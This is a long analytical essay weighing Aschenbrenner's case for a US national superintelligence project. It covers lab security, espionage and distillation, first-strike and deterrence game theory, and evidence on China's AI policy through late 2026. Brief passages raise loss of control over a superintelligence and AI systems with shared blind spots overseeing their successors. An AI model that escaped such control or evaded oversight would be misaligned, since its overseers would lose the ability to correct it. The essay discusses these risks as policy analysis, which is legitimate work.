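The Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model, did not keep its technology secure. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security officers had cleared, worked at Los Alamos and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. By a common estimate, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, about as long as the lead Aschenbrenner hopes to protect. He admits that the government's record is imperfect, and his list of feats by state hackers includes the theft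 of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

Aschenbrenner's main example of secrecy that worked came from scientists acting on their own. In 1940, more than a year before the full-scale American project began, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. A German physicist then made a faulty measurement, had nothing to check it against, and rejected graphite, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed the German bomb programme. However, this was a small secret among a few people, and an AI lab has far more to protect.

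Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI agree with Aschenbrenner about the danger but give further reasons to doubt that government control would remove it. Their study of how to build a national project, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers, special forces operators and lab executives. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher repeated a joke that their own employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Outsiders can't check most of this because the sources are anonymous, but the Harrises had unusually good access.

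They also found that American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise for spying or sabotage. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan. A national project built from the same parts could have Chinese backdoors from the start, and moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. The Project would also take on the labs' researchers, many of whom are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government is known to pressure people with family or money in China. It would have to accept some of that risk or do without many of the people who know how to build the systems.

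Harris and Harris still want the government to prepare for a national project, with a new data centre designed for security from the start. But they say the country must solve these problems whether or not it launches one, and they recommend steps it could take immediately without one. Most labs had improved their security somewhat since the pair's earlier investigation, but not enough to stay ahead of Chinese operations.

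### What secrecy would hide

Much of what the public knows about the labs' poor security comes from employees who talked about it. Harris and Harris relied on whistleblowers, some of whom said that executives had shut down calls for better protection. Aschenbrenner says he lost his job for sharing a document with outsiders. He counts the power to threaten leakers with prison among the government's advantages, so someone who did what he did might go to prison under the system he proposes.

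Forethought worries that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. Competing labs have both, because they can test each other's released models and gain from finding faults. Outside scrutiny matters particularly for alignment. If AI systems that share blind spots are checking their successors, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the project would need outsiders to look for problems that everyone inside had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. A level 5 facility could offer that access only to people with clearances.

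Secrecy would also hinder safety researchers inside the project. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this is particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone trying to find out why a model lies might not be allowed to know how another team trained it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that state-proof security would slow safety research "a lot", along with work on capabilities. Aschenbrenner's 10% is only an example, and the actual slowdown could be much larger.

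He replies that a lab's precautions won't matter if China has stolen its weights and runs the same system without them. That is a good reason to accept some loss of openness, but it doesn't make hidden failures less dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes reducing this danger through regular reports to senior officials, extra reports whenever a model shows worrying abilities, formal channels for dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Technical staff could also call an emergency pause. These arrangements would help bad news reach the people in charge, but those people might be under heavy pressure to ignore it. The Project would have few outside critics, who would be free of that pressure.

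### Copying without breaking in

Aschenbrenner thought that failing to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fall far behind because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. In June 2026, *A Two-Year Scorecard* graded that forecast as wrong. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models, at a fraction of the price. In December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and some months behind.

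The grade is a little harsh, since Aschenbrenner had said that American labs would pull far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and complained in the same chapter that they were leaking them. If Chinese labs kept up by stealing, he was right about the danger. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much they stole, but they clearly had other means, since DeepSeek made real advances in model design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these innovations helped it compete with American models using much less computing power, although its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments.

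Another route is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company asks the stronger model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training data. It doesn't need to enter the lab or obtain the weights, so guards and shielded rooms don't prevent this.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. OpenAI has alleged that Chinese companies distilled its models, and Chinese labs have scraped millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The scorecard's writer found the allegations credible but thought they made it harder to tell where the Chinese models' performance came from. One online commenter claimed that China had no frontier labs, only labs that distil other companies' models. That is probably too strong, given DeepSeek's own innovations, but how much distillation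 contributed to the Chinese models is still unclear.

The scorecard's writer thinks distillation weakens Aschenbrenner's position, because secrecy gives little lasting advantage if rivals can cheaply reproduce what a model does. A commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on a durable advantage for the leading companies. The writer granted that open models could keep up without eliminating that advantage, but maintained that if anyone can download a nearly equal model months later, locking down the labs "buys time, not denial". The writer would reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models, or if distillation turned out to explain most of the open models' performance and someone found a lasting way to block it.

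Distillation matters less for a system that can do AI research, because a rival can copy a model this way only by querying it. A lab could prevent that by keeping its automated researcher for internal use. The leading labs already have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a gap of three to six months between released models may well understate the gap between the best systems. A thief who stole the weights would have the whole system at once, without having to train an imitation.

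The success of Chinese models does limit what security can achieve before that point. If Chinese labs can stay within months of the frontier through their own research and distillation, stopping every theft would preserve a lead of months, not the one to two years that Aschenbrenner considers a reasonable margin for safety. To get a longer lead, the United States might have to stop selling its best models and lose revenue that helps pay for the next generation.

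Aschenbrenner can reply that the lead will widen once AI does most of the research, because a few months at that pace could equal years of ordinary progress. If he is right, a theft would do the most damage during those months. This is a strong argument for giving an automated researcher the highest level of protection possible, whether it belongs to a private lab or to The Project. METR has already found AI speeding up research at Anthropic, so Anthropic may need that protection before any merger could happen.

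## Whether the pursuit of a decisive advantage makes war more likely

If The Project kept its secrets, China could no longer keep up by stealing American work. Aschenbrenner expects its leaders to accept a deal once they know they have lost. Several critics think they might attack before then, and that his own claims about superintelligence explain why.

### How a lead would win a war

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the contest with China, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

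Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress. A country two or three years ahead would have about the same advantage that the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

This arithmetic doesn't support his suggestion that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Three months would be worth perhaps three years of ordinary progress, and having equipment three years out of date doesn't make an army collapse. He relies instead on the intelligence explosion, which might take the leader from roughly human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI in a few months. The first superintelligences might then shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers. He calls this plausible,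 but is much more confident that a lead of a couple of years would be decisive.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead in AI would probably be decisive even against China, which has nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq in 1991. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and that millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak up on and sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

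### Whether a lead could be decisive

Sam Harsimony, an early critic of the essay, rejected most of this. He thought that rivals would catch up quickly, that building the hardware for a big advantage would take more than a few years, and that nobody could disable a nuclear arsenal in time. Mowshowitz sided with Aschenbrenner. He expected the leader to pull further ahead unless someone stole the weights, and he thought a true superintelligence would find a way to disable nuclear weapons or defend against them, though he couldn't say how. If superintelligence was possible, he was 90% confident that a few months' lead would be enough.

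Two guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez later pointed out that a country can't test a disarming strike on a rival's actual nuclear arsenal, so its leaders could hardly ever be certain that it would work. They thought a 95% effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. Analysts usually estimate that China has about 600 warheads, and such a strike would leave 30 of them. The guests saw more promise in a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, but nobody can test that on the real target either.

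Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical, but says the strike would have to destroy almost every missile silo, mobile launcher and nuclear-armed submarine. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, accepts that superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a "wonder weapon", but notes that predictions about AI change almost monthly. A disarming strike would also be difficult to test, and that problem seems hard to solve with intelligence alone, because even a superintelligence would have to persuade a president to risk dozens of cities on an untried plan.

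The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a different reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. They suppose that no single stage of AI progress is decisive, so a country at stage 30 might beat one at stage 15 but not one at stage 29. The leader would then need a very large lead to dominate, and rivals could shrink that lead by stealing weights, distilling models or sabotaging data centres. An intelligence explosion might still create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage to use.

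Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, adds that a much more powerful country can't always impose its will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Aschenbrenner could answer that destroying an enemy's forces is easier than choosing its government, as the Gulf War showed. But he also wants the United States to enforce limits on superintelligence worldwide, which would take lasting control and not just one victory. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, likewise asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two. If it stands by while its rivals catch up, it has gained very little.

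Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive is fairly believable if the lead is several years and the superintelligence is real, but it is mostly speculation for a lead of months against a nuclear power. A government can feel threatened without proof of the claim, though, and the more serious objection applies even if he is right.

### The reason to strike first

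*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes two assumptions from the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the state that builds it first. The second is that states understand this and act rationally, with survival as their main goal. Without the second assumption, the United States would have no reason to fear that China will race.

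Nuclear powers avoid fighting each other because each could answer an attack by destroying some of the attacker's cities. A decisive advantage would remove that protection, so China would have to regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. China would also have to act before the project finished, because afterwards it could no longer resist. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an online essay, compares this to the United States building a device that could shoot down every Soviet missile, and argues that Moscow would have had to do something drastic before the device was ready.

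An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, so Katzke and Futerman expect something more limited, such as a cyberattack, a conventional strike or conceivably a small nuclear one. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), lists data centres, chip factories and research facilities as possible targets. If the alternative was permanent subordination, Chinese leaders might gamble that Washington would not start a full nuclear war over the loss of a few facilities.

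Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and think that all of them fail:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to.
- The United States might hide how far it has got. That would be very hard for a project of this size.
- China might think that it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. But then the race would be close, and there would be no time to spare for safety.

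If Chinese spies can get into The Project, China keeps up and the American lead disappears. But if the better security Aschenbrenner demands keeps them out, China has one less way to protect itself and more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also note that extreme security tends to put everything in one place, which makes The Project an easier target.

Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", at least at first, and explains in a footnote that everyone will want to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead. He also notes that the date he predicts for AGI coincides with a common estimate of when China will be ready to invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Katzke and Futerman think that trying to gain a large lead creates the danger of war, but Aschenbrenner thinks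 such a lead is the best way to get through it.

The evidence for how governments would behave is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build superintelligence, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024. In the game, the sides that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players presumably accept from the start that the technology will be decisive, so the result shows how they act on that belief and is little evidence of whether real governments would share it.

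If the two assumptions are true, the later stages of a race are also more dangerous. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if that country lost control. A lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves extremely fast, which would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the country could therefore lose the democracy it was trying to protect, even if it won the race.

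### The payoffs of a race

A defender of racing can accept all this and still say a race is unavoidable, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. This table uses their numbers and lists the payoff to the United States first in each pair and the payoff to China second, where higher is better.

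| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman print each 0 and 2 in the opposite order. Read in the usual way, that would make holding back the best choice in every case, but their text describes the game shown here.)

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The United States should therefore do whatever it expects China to do, and the same is true for China. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes.

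Changing one payoff turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country racing alone gets 12 instead of 2. The United States still prefers racing if China races, because 1 is more than 0. But it now also prefers racing if China holds back, because 12 is more than 10, so mutual restraint is no longer stable.

The same payoff determines how much the two sides need to trust each other. Let p be the probability that China holds back, and T the payoff for racing alone. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth Tp + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

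p > 1/(11 − T)

With T at 2, the United States needs to be only about 11% sure that China will hold back. With T at 9, it needs to be more than 50% sure, and as T approaches 10 it needs to be almost certain. Katzke and Futerman argue similarly that inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation of an agreement. That is true if racing alone is nearly as bad as they think, but much less so if racing alone is tempting.

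They rate racing alone so low because a country that does it could still provoke a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its democracy. Aschenbrenner would rate it much higher, because he thinks the United States could probably align superintelligence if it had enough of a lead. Two governments with the same intelligence about China could therefore believe they were in different games, depending on how far they trusted their alignment researchers.

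Some readers of *The Manhattan Trap* objected online that it treats a state's interests and its people's interests as the same. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries, while a government concerned with its own power would rather race alone. Another reader thought that commercial pressure at home would overwhelm any wish to cooperate and turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can partly answer the first objection, since leaders would also die in a catastrophe. But a leader who expects to gain enormous power may accept a risk that the public would refuse. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states care mainly about survival, which rules out this possibility without argument.

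Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state that cares only about survival would build superintelligence. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will go ahead, despite a 10% chance of ending humanity. They would hold back only if they became convinced that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

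Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race makes many kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

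With these numbers, however, a country still loses nothing by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely even for the winner, but they don't deduct anything for that when a country races alone. Their argument justifies a deduction, and any deduction would make the payoff for racing alone lower than the payoff for mutual restraint, producing a trust dilemma.

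They also point out that a table like this treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they don't think any government is in that position.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like Katzke and Futerman, they predicted that states would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but they thought the threat of such action could keep the peace. A state would not make a bid for dominance, they argued, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first in secret, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort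 by bombing its data centres. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought sabotage was easy enough that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the leading AI powers. On this view, The Project would invite an attack. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to continue competing in ordinary economic and military uses of AI.

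The threat is less credible if sabotage doesn't work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving states with strong hackers. A national project would be better protected than most targets, and might use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. If it reached RAND's fifth level of security, a rival could threaten it only with missiles. Deterrence would then depend on a threat to bomb a nuclear power, and the rival would have to carry out that threat or back down.

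It is also hard to know what to attack. Big data centres are easy to see, but better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one building, and they gradually reduce the size of the cluster that a country needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it for good. They also describe how a state could wrongly believe that its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, fire missiles at it and start a nuclear crisis. One online reader of *The Manhattan Trap* suggested that China could hide a cluster inside a factory that already used enormous amounts of power.

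Deterrence also works only on a government that believes its rivals consider its project intolerable and will act on that belief. A government that thinks of AI as an ordinary industry might cross its rivals' red line without noticing. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts that sufficiently strong AI would presumably upend nuclear deterrence, but a state facing superintelligence would not know in advance what it was about to face. That makes it hard to define a clear red line.

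Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still take deterrence by sabotage seriously, because a delay would give people time to work on alignment and to negotiate. They can't say whether this deterrence would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would. Their uncertainty seems justified, since a race gives rivals the same reasons to attack without any agreed warning.

### Waiting for a clear moment

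*The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both assume that a government can tell when a rival's project is about to become decisive. If progress is gradual and uncertain, there may never be an obvious moment to strike. Online critics of *The Manhattan Trap* expected a smooth path from commercially useful AI to superintelligence, with no clear point at which an ordinary AI programme becomes a threat to other countries' survival.

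Katzke and Futerman reply that if progress is gradual, either rivals can keep pace and nobody gains a decisive advantage, or they can see early on that they are losing and intervene long before the end. The second half of this reply is doubtful, because a state can see that a rival is ahead without knowing that the lead will be decisive.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese planners think there is a 3% chance each month that the United States will pull irreversibly ahead, and a 30% chance that attacking its data centres would lead to nuclear war. In any given month, waiting looks much safer. But if they wait for two years, there is about a 52% chance that they will have waited too long:

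1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

Planners who looked only one month ahead might never attack, while those who worked out the whole sum might decide to attack at some point but couldn't use it to determine when.

The evidence from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how little information such planners would have. Even with inside access, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. Chinese intelligence might know more than METR did if it has penetrated the labs as deeply as Harris and Harris believe. But nobody could tell from an estimate of the speedup in which month an American lead would become decisive.

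In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a nuclear power gets close to a decisive advantage before its rivals find out. The rivals don't attempt serious sabotage, because they underestimate the danger and the leading power offers them small concessions. This is a plausible way for a race to end without a war, but it depends on the rivals making a mistake, which a government could hardly count on.

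Uncertainty can also start wars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence well before anyone has superintelligence. Better surveillance could reveal where submarines and mobile launchers are, and a country that only suspected its rival of having this ability might put its missiles on higher alert. Autonomous weapons could do a lot of damage without clearly crossing a red line, and faster decisions would give leaders less time to talk to each other. A false alarm is more dangerous in these conditions, especially if the US and China are already in a crisis over Taiwan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that AI might make some military decisions more reliable.

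Experts have not settled which period is more dangerous. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous time before AGI or from the race itself. They also consider whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive weapons in more hands. Mateusz writes that a race could end with no decisive advantage for anyone, leaving the United States and China in a standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons and less trust than if neither had raced.

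The lack of a clear moment is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to avoid a war. *Situational Awareness* proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win, partly to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project. The United States would never make this offer if the outcome stayed unclear. If the outcome did become clear, Chinese leaders would learn that they were losing just as their last chance to attack ran out, and they would have to trust a promise of non-interference that nobody could later force the United States to keep. They would find an earlier offer easier to believe, because China could still respond if the United States broke its promise.

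## Whether there was a race with China, and whether the essay fed it

China's leaders would have reason to attack The Project or race against it only if they believed superintelligence could decide which country dominates. In June 2024 there was little sign that they believed this, and Aschenbrenner did not claim that they did. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he described what he expected "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". Several critics replied that the race he feared had not begun, and that an essay like his could help start it.

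### The expected adversary

Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese language models in 2024 were no better than those of second-tier American labs, and that China had produced none of the recent breakthroughs. But he predicted that China would be "a formidable adversary," and compared writing it off to writing Google off in late 2022, when OpenAI had just released ChatGPT and seemed far ahead. Google then concentrated on AI, and within a year and a half it was a serious competitor. He expected Chinese leaders to respond in the same way once AI started to automate software engineering and investors valued AI companies at $10 trillion.

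He thought China could compete if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Building on that scale takes chips and electricity. Chinese factories could already make chips with the same manufacturing process as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, though Huawei's version cost two to three times as much for the same performance as an equivalent from Nvidia. Aschenbrenner thought China could afford the difference. By his figures, making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of the selling price, and chips make up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing cost three times as much in China, a data centre would therefore cost at most about a quarter more:

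0.2 × 0.6 × (3 − 1) = 0.24

This answers the worry about price but not about quantity, and Aschenbrenner admitted that nobody knew how many of these chips China could make. He was more confident about China's electricity supply. Over a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had hardly grown.

Aschenbrenner allowed that the Chinese government might prove incompetent, or might stifle AI with regulation because it feared for its own rule. But he didn't think the United States should count on either, and wanted it to plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". A planning assumption is harder to refute than a forecast, because it can be sensible to prepare for something that probably won't happen, though much less so if the preparations make it more likely.

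Bensinger thought the Chinese leadership's appetite for AGI was "remarkably small". He expected Chinese leaders to be less excited by the prize than worried that a race would leave them behind or endanger their regime. In his view, Aschenbrenner had imagined a future problem into being and then sought a very complicated solution. In a comment collected in Mowshowitz's *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, Ngo called a reckless race "far less inevitable" than Aschenbrenner had made it seem. Ngo pointed out that the US and China were not yet in a second Cold War, and thought that as events became more frightening, their leaders might start to feel that they were "all riding the same tiger".

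An online commenter replied to Ngo that the United States had treated China as an adversary since about 2010, and that China would not back down out of kindness or because it was behind in AI. Mowshowitz, whose view fell between theirs, gave a 50% chance that China or another country would become a serious rival if the United States didn't choose to stop for years. He was about 80% confident that neither government had yet understood what AGI would mean, but allowed that one of them might have understood and be keeping quiet.

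### China's effort to late 2026

Part of this disagreement is about what "race" means. Chinese companies are trying to match American ones, and by 2026 their best open models were only months behind, partly through distillation. But Aschenbrenner's case for The Project requires the Chinese state to be making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first, and competition between companies is not evidence that it is.

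The most detailed account of what the Chinese state was doing is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing and shrinking population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that make a whole economy more productive, while American officials who expect a decisive advantage tend to compare it to the atomic bomb.

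A government doesn't have to publish its real plans, so the wording of these documents is fairly weak evidence. Better evidence is that, according to Transformer, the Chinese government had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power. Training a superintelligence would probably take enormous data centres and a great many scarce chips, which would be about as hard for China to hide as The Project would be for the United States.

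Spending also suggests that China was not making an all-out effort. American companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up whose chief executive has said he wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's large technology companies spend far more than Zhipu. Alibaba, which also says it is pursuing AGI, announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Its American competitors were still investing much more.

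Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to get to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, believes that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. They might do so if they had more of both, so some of China's restraint may result from American export controls and could end if Chinese chipmakers caught up.

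China's policy on imported chips is stronger evidence against a race. A commenter on the March 2026 audit of Aschenbrenner's predictions pointed out that the Chinese government had discouraged and delayed imports of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the A100, and seemed to care more about building up Huawei. A government that thought a few months could decide its survival would surely buy the best chips it could. Chinese leaders may be preparing for a contest lasting many years, for which they want chips that Washington can't cut off. But Aschenbrenner wrote about a contest that might be over by 2030.

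American policy didn't follow the essay either. Aschenbrenner had called the export controls on chips "an incredibly prescient move" and wanted the government to go much further. Dubach counts the later loosening of those controls among the political developments that went against the essay. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. For much of this period, then, Washington was willing to sell China advanced chips and Beijing was reluctant to buy them, which is not how one would expect two governments in a race for survival to behave.

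The retrospective audits cover China in less detail than computing power. The March 2026 audit at first contained little about China, and a section was added after a reader objected that an arms race was the crux of the essay. That reader saw no evidence of such a race, and thought China was still several years from making a capable chip, much later than Aschenbrenner had expected. Another commenter thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, even allowing for distillation, and gave Aschenbrenner some credit for this, but found little or no sign of a Chinese push based on ever-larger training runs. These are informal opinions, and public evidence can't rule out a large Chinese espionage effort, which Harris and Harris believe is already under way.

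### The draft export controls

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. This looks more like what Aschenbrenner predicted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes some of the planned bans. They cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, AI agents that serve national defence, and methods for designing chips in stacked layers. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) notes that Chinese AI companies expanding overseas could face more clearly defined restrictions.

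The draft also has large gaps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through APIs. Technology that companies have already released as open source is exempt, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the revision as routine management not directed at any specific country, but this is weak evidence because governments usually say it about export controls. The draft did appear while Chinese and American officials were making progress in talks on AI safety, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted.

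The controls show that Chinese officials now regard their best AI as worth protecting, whereas in 2024 Aschenbrenner described China as copying American open models. But they don't show that those officials expect AI to decide a war. Twelve of the 40 technologies on the 2026 list are in solar power and five are in biomedicine, so the ministries seem to have treated AI as one of several industries in which China has something to lose. Harsimony had also compared AI to solar power in 2024, asking readers to imagine how much worse off the world would be if someone had started a "solar arms race".

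On the evidence so far, Bensinger and Ngo's description of China in 2024 was more accurate than a reader of the essay would have expected, and it was still mostly right in the autumn of 2026. But Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed, because he tied it to events that are only now happening, as AI begins to automate research at the leading American labs. If he is right, Chinese leaders should respond within a year or two by pooling the country's computing power, spending much more state money and stopping their companies from giving models away. The October draft is perhaps a small step towards the last of these. If China's leaders still haven't reacted after American AI has clearly transformed AI research, it will be hard to argue that they were always going to race.

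### Securitisation

Some critics' main objection was that Aschenbrenner's essay was performative, meaning that it could help create the situation it claimed to describe. They thought this mattered more than whether his forecast was accurate. Gideon Futerman gave the fullest version of this argument in July 2024, using a theory from a 1998 book on international security by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

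In the theory, securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Somebody with enough authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the relevant audience accepts this, it becomes legitimate to take measures that would normally be unthinkable, such as detention without trial or confining a whole population to its homes. The process fails if the audience isn't persuaded.

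Futerman uses an example to argue that the size of a danger doesn't by itself determine whether a country responds with force. Suppose one country builds a coal power station near its border, and the pollution kills ten people a year in the country next door. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, everyone would treat it as an attack, and bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

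Scholars call it macrosecuritisation when someone presents a threat to a whole civilisation, or to all of humanity, as a matter of survival. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why this so often fails. He wrote in the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, which friends and colleagues shared in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that states have repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. He attributed this to a contest between two ways of describing the same danger, either as a technology that threatens everyone, so that countries must restrain themselves together, or as a rival country that threatens the nation, so that the nation must get ahead.

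Sears looked at ten dangers and found that the great powers reached at least partial agreement on four: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer. They failed to agree on the international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity and artificial intelligence. He studied three of the ten in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. When the great powers came to see a danger mainly as a matter of national security, they put their own security ahead of everyone's survival.

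Ten cases are not many, and some of the verdicts are debatable. In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2023) asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought Sears could have included the superpowers' agreed limits on anti-ballistic missiles as another success.

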